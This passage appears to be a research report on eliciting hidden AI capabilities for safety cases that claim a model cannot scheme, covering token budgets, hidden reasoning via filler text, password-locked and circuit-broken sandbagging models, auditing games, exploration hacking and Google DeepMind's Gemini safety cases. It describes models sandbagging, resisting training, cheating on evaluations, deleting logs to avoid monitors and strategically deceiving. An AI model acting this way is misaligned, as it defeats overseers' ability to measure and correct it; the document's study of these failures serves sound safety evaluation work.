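| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
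| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. In medicine the usual budget is tiny, yet a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. On *InfoOrgBench*, setting GPT-5.6 Terra to a higher reasoning effort used 12% more tokens and lowered the average by 1.0 points, which is within the margin of error. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code, and least where feedback is missing or unreliable.

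On this account, a larger token budget should help with some scheming prerequisites more than others. It should help a model find the configuration setting that has disabled its tool, because the model can try things and see what happens. It may help less when a model is trying to slip something past a silent monitor, since the model gets no feedback. Nobody seems to have published curves of performance against budget for either task.

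Testers must also decide whether to spend a budget on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that, with the same total budget, ten short runs beat one long run by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by about 3 in mathematics. The advantage tended to be smaller for newer models, and three of them did worse in mathematics with ten short runs. A test that relied only on many short attempts would therefore understate the abilities of the models that are best at long, connected work, which lasting deception requires.

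Doing both is expensive. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, the 5,840 runs needed to bound pass@100 would cost about $58,000 for a single task. Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest total cost per success, which makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal. But it is the wrong budget for claiming that a model can't do a task, because harder successes may require more, and a scheming model spending its developer's money would have less reason to stop there.

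### Reasoning without visible steps

Longer reasoning can expose a schemer because monitors can read it. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving model at Anthropic would have been caught almost immediately through written notes. A developer may therefore want to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and the result also depends on elicitation.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic problems. They showed each model ten solved examples, then asked for immediate answers with no written working. They repeated the test with meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, inserted before the answer. This text is the same for every problem, so it carries no information about any of them, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before answering.

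Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Other models gained little or got slightly worse. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is unreliable. The researchers could not insert the text themselves, so the model had to write it, and they warn that this can change which answers enter the sample.

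The right filler was hard to predict. For the open model Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that hurt most with no solved examples helped most with five or ten. Lists of animals or colours cut a larger Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, largely because the model stopped giving answers in the requested format. A tester who tried only one filler and one prompt could have concluded that filler was useless or harmful.

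In another experiment, the system prompt also told Claude Opus 4.5 to print "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd, so the model had to determine whether the product was odd without writing it out. Filler raised its success on odd cases from 33.5% to 44.5% without reducing accuracy on even cases. On two harder rules, it succeeded at most 10% of the time, with or without filler. Because the instruction was explicit, these results measure ability and are not evidence that the model would hide anything of its own accord.

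These abilities are small compared with what the same models can do with visible reasoning, and they fit METR's conclusion that the best models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The mechanism is also uncertain. In one setting, the gain remained when researchers blocked the filler text from drawing on the question, so the model can't have been using that space to work on the problem. But a developer who argues that its model has to write down its plans is claiming that the model is unable to plan without doing so, and a change in meaningless text can shift the evidence for that claim by ten points.

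### Scoring rules

Testers can still change the result after the runs are finished by deciding what counts as a success. In the extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated its cheating. The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. R&D World notes that the highest is well outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while raising the token limit twentyfold in AISI's hacking tests lengthened the time horizon about sevenfold.

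The score on a stealth test also depends on which runs the testers count. Suppose a model completes its secret task in 12 of 100 runs, and a monitor flags 7 of those 12. In 3 of the other 5, the model escaped notice by deleting a log that the test's designers had meant to be off limits. The model scores 12% if the testers count every completed task, 5% if they count only the unnoticed ones, and 2% if they also exclude the runs with deleted logs. The 2% figure is the hardest to justify in a claim that the model is unable to scheme, because an overseer in a real deployment would have missed those three runs too.

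## Whether training recovers an ability that a model withholds

Better scaffolds, more attempts and larger token budgets help only if a model is trying to perform well. Proponents of the three views also disagree about fine-tuning. Those who hold the strict view expect training to remove deliberate underperformance, while sceptics doubt that anyone can tell when it has. To test this, researchers measure how much ability each method recovers in model organisms whose true ability is known.

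### How the experiments work

The experiments share a design with four steps:

1. The researchers choose a model with a known ability, such as answering biology questions.
2. They train it to hide the ability unless the prompt contains a key, usually a password. Without the key, the model gives wrong answers or imitates a much weaker model.
3. They try to bring the ability back with a method that doesn't use the key.
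4. They compare the new score with the score the model gets when it has the key.

If the model scores l when locked, u when unlocked with the key, and e after elicitation, the recovered share is

R = (e − l)/(u − l)

A model that scores 25% when locked, 65% with the password and 57% after fine-tuning has an R of 80%, because fine-tuning recovers 32 of the 40 points that the password restores. An R above 100% means that the method added something beyond what the password restores, which may be new skill.

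Most experiments use password-locked models. A circuit-broken model is a harder case. Researchers make one by training a password-locked model further, so that its internal activity as well as its answers change when the password is missing.

### The first password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced the design in 2024. The researchers used passwords to lock the ability of 7-billion-parameter models to write code, solve mathematics problems, explain bugs and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam. Without the password, most of the models imitated Pythia-1B, a much smaller model.

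On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. With enough demonstrations, the models came close to their unlocked scores on every task except explaining bugs. The researchers suspected that the models could not imitate the reference answers for that task well, since training on examples in the unlocked model's own style removed the shortfall.

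Training also restored performance on problems it didn't cover. When the researchers trained on 512 demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics, performance usually returned on the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked range worked much less well.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases in which testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. After 50 rounds, the model had recovered most of its hidden ability in coding and bug explanation. The method did much worse in mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed completely.

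Reinforcement learning can miss an ability that a model, for whatever reason, almost never shows, because training may not contain a single success. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and most training runs of 50 such rounds would contain no successes.

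The researchers worried that their locks were unrealistic because they had added them late in training, and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. They tested this with tiny models trained from the start to hide part of a toy skill. They could still unlock these models, but it took two to four times as much data. Nobody knows whether the same multiple would hold for a frontier model.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

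*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods on password-locked and circuit-broken models. Its tasks were code generation and multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden knowledge on the multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on both tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

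A well-chosen prompt can recover the ability that these model organisms withhold, which suggests that they are poor stand-ins for a model determined to look weak. The researchers who built the 2024 models had said that these were poorly suited to testing prompts, because they had made no special effort to make the models resist them.

### Testers who did not know which models were locked

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something and on which tasks, but a developer with a new model doesn't know either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore had one team build models and another try to find the sandbaggers among them. The teams played two games, each with two sandbaggers and three benign models.

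The first game was a trial with simple organisms. The testers caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The second game was much harder. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tasks by imitating a smaller Llama model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges in which the model uses tools to find hidden text. The other tests covered coding, hard science questions, general reasoning and tic-tac-toe.

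The testers had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They then had another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune each model on up to 16 demonstrations per test. The table gives their estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | True status | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
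| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The testers probably exaggerated some of these numbers, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model. Even so, they classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before they could train the models, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was a copy of the testers' trusted reference, a small Llama model, with added layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

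#### What one demonstration recovered

Taylor and colleagues were more successful at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The testers trained Cedar on a single correct transcript from each test they had time to cover. They repeated the training many times and kept the version that scored best. This raised Cedar above its unlocked score every time, and analysis after the game showed that it would also have worked on Oak.

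But the testers ran out of time before they could train any model on hacking. They trained Oak on general reasoning and coding, and when its hacking did not improve, they lowered their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging on hacking from 75% to 45%. Oak was in fact hiding something, so fine-tuning it on the wrong tasks had misled them. Cedar, which held back on many tasks, improved across the board. One demonstration from the science test raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points.

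Oak's result after the game also shows that gains are hard to interpret. Training on one hacking demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13. By the formula above, training recovered about 270% of the hidden ability, which makes no sense as a measure of sandbagging. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about the task, or the password may not have brought out everything Oak could do.

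Some of the benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Such gains matter most when a developer wants to know whether its model is deceptive, because the developer can't tell a model that was sandbagging from one that learned quickly.

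The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, much as developers do to make a helpful-only model. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model got better at the tests, and most scores fell. Earlier work had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, though often using data closer to the tests. The result is evidence against assuming that a helpful-only model has stopped sandbagging just because it has stopped refusing. It is therefore relevant to the view that careful prompting is enough.

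### Steering a model into its honest state

By August 2026, Le and colleagues had found a form of steering that works. Earlier attempts had added a fixed push to the model's internal activity. Their method, called reference-grafting, instead sets that activity to the value it has when the model is honest:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, written as a list of numbers. The direction v, which has length 1, separates the model's average activity when honest from its average when sandbagging. The product h·v measures how far the current activity lies along that direction, and t* is the honest value. The formula replaces h·v with t*. By default, the method does this at five layers, selected by testing which changes best make the locked model behave like the honest one.

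The researchers tried this on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using grade-school science questions. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. The researchers normally used about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging examples to find the direction, but two to five pairs were enough on the two models where they varied the number. In programming, the method recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised in code, but only 39% on a general model.

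The experiments also suggest why earlier steering failed. In one model, the researchers gradually moved the activity from the locked value to the honest one. The score stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way and then levelled off. A tester who had moved the activity only a third of the way would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model was not withholding an ability.

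However, the comparison with fine-tuning makes the new method look better than it should. To find the honest value of a password-locked model, Le and colleagues ran it with the password. The intervention doesn't use the password directly, but it depends on examples produced with it, which fine-tuning doesn't need. When they estimated the direction without the password on one small model, recovery dropped to about 28%.

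The researchers suggest getting the honest examples from a safe task and using them on a dangerous one. This recovered about 90% of the gap in one test, because the direction that separates honest from sandbagging behaviour was nearly the same for school science as for hazardous biology. But the result depended on how they had produced the sandbagging. A direction found by telling a model to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to do so. A developer who suspects natural sandbagging would therefore need examples of honest behaviour from the same model, on a task where it isn't sandbagging for some other reason.

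#### Circuit-broken models

On the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, reference-grafting recovered −11%, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, because it scored within four percentage points of its ceiling when given the password. This is the clearest case in these experiments of fine-tuning on demonstrations failing to recover an ability the model certainly had.

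Results for the released circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* show that a recovered score can also be misleading. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the recovered share was 35% when they counted only coherent answers. A test of stealth needs many coherent steps, so a good score on single letters would be weak evidence that the method had restored a usable ability.

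### Attention heads, and a failure of fine-tuning

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looked for sandbagging in how a model's attention heads work together. Attention heads are components that move information between words in the text. The researchers recorded every head's output on 400 questions, linked heads whose outputs rose and fell together, and sorted the heads into groups. When a model sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own groups. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links restored some of the hidden performance, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly.

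To get stronger results, Niyigaba and colleagues trained a small correction for each selected head and left the rest of the model unchanged. For locked models, they chose the heads without using the password. Instead, they approximated honest behaviour by starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly. They tested the methods on locked and circuit-broken versions of two Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. These were a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct model, also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy after elicitation.

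| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Starting the reply for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training corrections for selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

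On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than two simple prompts, which seems to contradict the earlier experiments. The study doesn't report the scores with the password, so readers can't calculate what share of the hidden ability each method recovered, but fine-tuning clearly left a good deal of it hidden. If these questions had four options, as in the study's main benchmarks, guessing would score about 25%. The locked instruct model scored below that even after full fine-tuning, which suggests that it was still avoiding correct answers or giving them in the wrong format.

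The training data may explain the failure. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while *The Elicitation Game* had hidden WMDP knowledge in these models. If they tested the models on WMDP, the training covered different material from the test. Oak's hacking ability had also stayed hidden when the testers trained the model on other tasks.

Too few demonstrations could also be a cause. In a separate experiment with a model prompted to sandbag, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on four examples gave an average score of 77.0% on science questions, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points across five runs. Sixteen examples raised the average to 91.8% and cut the standard deviation to 1.0. A developer who fine-tuned only once on four examples could have got a very low score by chance and mistaken it for inability. Repeating the training with other examples is an easy way to catch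 this.

### When reinforcement learning fails

When nobody can write demonstrations, a developer has to use reinforcement learning, which is vulnerable to exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built locked versions of Qwen3-14B and checked whether reinforcement learning could recover what they hid. Unlike in the 2024 experiments, several of them kept their low scores:

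- On KernelBench, a test of programming for graphics chips, the locked model stayed well below the original model's score for more than 500 training steps. A version that the researchers had only told to underperform recovered within 100.
- On the biology questions of WMDP, one locked model rose from 25% to over 50%, while another stayed at its starting level.
- On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the original model passed about 65% of the checks and the locked model about 20%. The most thoroughly locked version stayed low, while a weakly locked one reached two to three times its starting score.
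- On biology questions with a search tool, training made the locked model worse when a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation, though the reward was for correct answers. The same happened on VCT, a virology test.

These results are convincing because the controls show that the training itself worked. The same training improved the original model's scores on the biology questions, and the models that hid abilities only in certain contexts kept or improved their scores in other contexts.

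Fine-tuning on correct examples recovered the hidden abilities. After ten steps, accuracy on the marked biology questions rose from 80% to 98%. On BigCodeBench, even the most thoroughly locked model recovered within about 100 steps. The researchers trained it on examples from a smaller Qwen model, keeping only the good ones. This is encouraging for tasks that a weaker model sometimes completes, because a developer can select the successes without knowing how to produce them. It doesn't help with a stealth task that no weaker model can do.

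#### Which checks detected the locked models

Jang and colleagues also asked another AI model to rate how suspicious the attempts looked. It reliably distinguished the locked models from smaller models that were simply less able, even when it saw only their final code and explanations. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the weights also exposed the lock, because it raised the score on the tasks where the model was holding back and lowered it on the others.

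Reading transcripts and adding noise both worked less well in other tests. The testers in the auditing game read many of Cedar's transcripts, with help from AI tools, and found nothing suspicious. Cedar wrote no reasoning about underperforming, whereas the models built by Jang and colleagues did. Taylor and colleagues found that noise also improved some unlocked models, so testers could not reliably use it to identify the sandbaggers. In the eleven models that Le and colleagues studied, noise recovered at most 3% of the hidden ability. Finding no sign of sandbagging with either check is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying.

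Jang and colleagues then looked at whether frontier models might hold back during training without being built to do so. When the models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about limiting their own exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when it was in the prompt. Reasoning about a strategy is much easier than carrying it out over a long training run. The researchers concluded that current models lacked the tendency to act on such plans more than the ability to make them.

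### How far the organisms resemble natural sandbaggers

The withheld abilities are mostly answering multiple-choice questions and writing code. The hacking challenges come closest to the long, tool-using work that scheming would involve, but no model in the experiments withholds stealth or situational awareness. The high recovery rates are therefore limited evidence that training would recover those two abilities, because demonstrations work differently for them.

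A demonstration on one science question can show the model that it should answer correctly without revealing the answers to other questions, but a demonstration in a situational-awareness test may reveal the very thing the model is supposed to discover. If the task is to find a setting that has disabled a tool, a transcript in which another model opens the configuration file teaches the model where to look. The model would then be learning the solution, as the models learned the winning moves in tic-tac-toe. If the final test required a different discovery, the model could still hold back there, as Oak did.

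Researchers also built the withholding into these models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that really sandbag. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule about when to perform badly, but a model that sandbags for its own reasons might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, for example by cooperating only during training.

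*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gives two more reasons why its results may be too optimistic. The researchers trained the models to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made those abilities unusually easy to elicit. They also taught the weak model to attempt the tasks in the same way as the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some good answers to reward, whereas a model that sandbags on its own might never produce any.

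In other ways, a natural sandbagger might be easier to detect than Cedar. Cedar was trained when and how to underperform, so it did not have to reason about it. A natural sandbagger might have to work this out in its written reasoning, where monitors could catch it. It might also make clumsier mistakes. In the trial game, one sandbagger was trained on examples written by a model told to underperform, and some of its errors were obviously intentional. But being easier to detect doesn't mean that natural sandbagging would be easier to remove through training.

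### Whether the source of the underperformance matters

In his Redwood Research post, Clymer replies that the effect of training should not depend much on why a model underperforms. If a demonstration makes correct answers more likely, it should do so whether the model had been following a password rule, copying human mistakes or protecting a secret goal.

The experiments partly support this. Fine-tuning on suitable demonstrations worked on models locked by imitation and on models that had learned to resist reinforcement learning. Reference-grafting, which does not change the weights, recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning instead of a password. But when one such model had learned to underperform while writing longer answers, in three of four runs grafting worked only when it damaged the model's fluency.

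The circuit-broken models are harder to reconcile with Clymer's reply. Le and colleagues started with a lock that fine-tuning could remove, changed how the model suppressed its answers, and found that fine-tuning then recovered at most 19%. The source of the suppression can therefore matter, at least when someone designed it to be hard to remove. The evidence is mixed, because fine-tuning brought the released circuit-broken base model to 58.4%, about as high as the best prompt. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce this kind of defence by accident, so Clymer could still be right about most natural cases.

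A better test would vary only the source of the underperformance. Researchers could start with several copies of a model that passes a set of stealth and situational-awareness tests, and make each copy fail for a different reason. One could have a password lock, and another could learn through reinforcement learning to fail whenever it recognises a test. A third would have no rule about when to fail, and would have to decide for itself that looking weak serves its goals. Taylor and colleagues suggest training a model on invented documents that describe its situation, to see whether it can sandbag undetected without such a rule.

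A separate team, unaware of how each copy was made, would then fine-tune all of them on the same sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations and test them on related but different tasks. The scores from before the change would serve as the measure of true ability, and a copy trained on unrelated material would show how much the extra training had damaged that ability. A weaker model given the same fine-tuning would show how much the demonstrations taught.

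If Clymer's reply is right, the three copies should recover at about the same rate. Developers would then have a good reason to rely on the much cheaper experiments with password-locked models. If the copy that chose to underperform still performs poorly after the others have recovered, high recovery rates on password-locked models would be weak evidence that training can recover the abilities a real schemer withholds.

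## What developers' published claims show about their elicitation

Developers cannot wait for such an experiment before deciding whether to release a model. Their safety documents show how much elicitation they did before claiming that a model could not scheme. Google DeepMind has made that claim in detail, first for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and then for two later models. Anthropic made a weaker claim in 2025 and warned that its elicitation might have been insufficient.

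### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an outside review from April 2026, divides the argument into two branches:

1. A misaligned model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, and the other is stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
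2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on proxy tasks for them.

Elicitation matters mainly to the second branch. The words "at least one" give Google some margin for error there, because its conclusion still holds if it is wrong about one of the abilities. If the tests had a 20% chance of missing the model's stealth and a 20% chance of missing its situational awareness, and these mistakes were independent, the chance of both would be 4%.

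The reviewers thought Google should have to show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do harm if its prompt contained the relevant facts, and an aware model with little stealth might persuade employees to reduce their oversight. Under this stricter requirement, the argument fails if the tests are wrong about either ability, and the chance of at least one mistake is 36%. If a single cause such as sandbagging spoils both sets of tests, the chance that the argument fails is 20% under both Google's version and the stricter one.

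The first branch determines how much stealth would be dangerous. Google reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees to succeed. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind this step and called it an "intuitive analogy".

The reviewers offered two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after deploying bad code. Neither accident involved concealment. They are good counterexamples to Google's main claim that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but weaker ones to a claim limited to scheming. Knight Capital's loss also falls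 below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows how much damage a single change can do once it passes routine checks. A misaligned model might therefore need less stealth than Google assumed, and a score that seemed safely low could be close to the level at which the model becomes dangerous.

### How the reviewers graded the evidence

The six-member review team spent about four person-months on the work and had little contact with Google. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They then graded the support on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

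| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence therefore moderately supported the narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Google's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claims about deployment, which are the ones a safety case needs.

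The reviewers did not publish numbers, because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective. As an illustration, if a model without the ability would certainly fail the tests and a model with it would fail 70% of the time, a failure should lower a 50% estimate that the model has the ability to only about 41%. The two team members who did the grading said the exercise improved their understanding but its outputs were not directly useful, so the grades are best read as informed opinion.

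The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tasks gave meaningful support to Google's claim. A third was a long strategic task that a model could fail through poor planning even if it was capable of stealth. The other two counted slightly against the claim. In one of these, current models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, although the reviewers thought this task measured persuasion more than stealth.

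In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model has to notice that it must change a setting before it can finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests.

The tests also mostly took place in a single session. A model that keeps notes or a memory might gradually work out its situation over many sessions, and these tests would miss that. A better prompt would not fix this, because the task gives the model no chance to accumulate knowledge across sessions.

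### Sandbagging and the undefined system

Google had acknowledged that sandbagging, awareness of the test or later improvements in scaffolding could make its results too low. The reviewers objected that it treated the results as reliable anyway. They said Google gave no argument for ruling out sandbagging, used no technique to counter it, and did not work out how the conclusion would change if some scores were false. They also found no elicitation techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities and no attempt to examine the model's internal activity.

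The reviewers found the circularity that Balesni and colleagues had warned about, and argued that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have an incentive to fail. That claim is slightly too strong, because an aware model might have no goal that failing would serve. But a safety case of this kind is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned, so Google could not argue that the model would try its best because it had good intentions.

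The reviewers also could not tell which system the claim covered. "AI model X" might mean the weights alone, the weights with a particular scaffold, or the full system, including tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers. They thought the stealth tests mainly examined the model in isolation. Scores can depend heavily on the scaffold, so a claim about weights tested in one scaffold does not automatically apply to the same weights in another.

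Google was equally vague about the deployment. It said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The wider the deployment, the more likely that some team will give the model better tools than the testers did. A case limited to one named agent in one named setting would be much easier to support.

Google limited the case to immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for ending it sooner, because the argument depends on the model lacking several abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. Planning and awareness of its own tools, for example, make a model a better product.

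Their most demanding objection would apply to any amount of elicitation. Engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no way to do this by testing a system only from the outside. Even under ideal assumptions, supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. Under this standard, developers would have to abandon inability claims based on test scores alone. The reviewers applied it because they assumed that the case supported a decision to deploy, but they could not establish whether Google had used the case that way or meant it as research, for which the standard is much too high.

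### What Google disclosed about Gemini 3 Pro

By November 2025, Google had addressed part of the criticism about sandbagging. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges in the same kind of tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached either of the company's two danger levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, it might significantly undermine human control.

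The disclosed elicitation differs between the agentic tests.

| Ability | Attempts at each task | Other elicitation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 75 | More steps and new tools, including web search |
| AI research | 24 of two hours each, scored as the best of 16 on most tasks | METR's scaffold, with minimal changes |
| Stealth and situational awareness | 50 | A scaffold that prompts the model to reason and reflect |

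For hacking, Google explained that it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the tests identical across generations, since older models are further from the danger levels. That is the right priority for a claim that a model is unable to do something. Google also mentions larger attempt budgets, although it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 attempts. It reports no similar upgrade to its tests of stealth and situational awareness, which it ran on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It concluded from its assessments of general ability that the final version was not materially more capable, but such assessments could miss an improvement specific to stealth.

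Google does not mention using a helpful-only model, fine-tuning on the tested abilities, or trying its methods on a model organism. A few months earlier, OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology and hacking before ruling out dangerous levels of ability in either, so this kind of fine-tuning was feasible for a large developer.

#### Checks of the transcripts

Google sampled transcripts to look for spurious failures. Staff read some of them and used Gemini to help sort the rest. For the agentic tests, the automated sorting covered 12 types of failure, including hallucinations, trouble with tools and error messages from the test environment. This resembles the sorting that METR recommends. Google does not report how many failures it found or whether correcting them changed any score.

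Google also ran automated checks for sandbagging in every area and manually reviewed transcripts for AI research and misalignment. It found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly identified its environment as artificial, but none in which it sandbagged.

One published extract shows why the low scores are still hard to interpret. In a situational-awareness test, the model had a calculator tool that gave wrong answers. It considered repairing the tool, then reasoned that in such environments it should usually accept a strange tool as it is, because a later check might require the tool's output. If the model stopped there, it would fail the test because it had guessed wrong about what the testers wanted, even though it had noticed the fault and thought of repairing it. METR's guidelines do not settle whether such a failure is spurious or real.

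In an extract from a stealth test, the model considered whether to "sandbag" by giving up its secret goal, since it would be stopped if monitors flagged it again. It decided to keep trying, and there is no sign that it was trying to hide its ability from the testers. The extract is mild evidence that it was making an effort on that run.

Google also checked the model's written reasoning and found 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. The transcripts are therefore worth reading, but Cedar, the sandbagger in the auditing game, underperformed without writing anything suspicious. Google's checks are thus evidence against deliberate, reasoned sandbagging, but much weaker evidence against a trained habit of doing badly on certain tasks.

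#### A finding of deception

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable" of stealth and situational awareness.

The formula that Balesni and colleagues use includes the chance that a model could scheme and the chance that it would if it could. Google had evidence that the second was not negligible, and was relying on the first to keep the risk low. Whether 50 attempts in one scaffold were enough therefore matters much more than it would for a model that had never shown any tendency to deceive.

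Outside testers provided some independent support. They examined whether the model could sabotage AI research and found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently successful on complex tasks with many steps. They thought it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way during internal use. But Google does not describe how the testers elicited the ability, so readers cannot tell whether the outside tests had the same weaknesses as Google's.

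Google's work on Gemini 3 Pro meets much of the least demanding standard, since it used a reasonable scaffold, repeated attempts and transcript checks, but it lacks the safety margin. Google says it allows for uncertainty when deciding whether a model has reached a danger level, but it set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the company can calculate how much under-elicitation would overturn the conclusion. The work does not meet the stricter standard of fine-tuning on the tested ability.

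### Three more challenges in three months

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Google concluded that the model was still below the alert threshold, which is set below the danger level to give early warning, because its performance on the other challenges was inconsistent.

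All three challenges are among the nine that the reviewers later described as variations on one pattern, so the model may have gained all three by learning a single trick.

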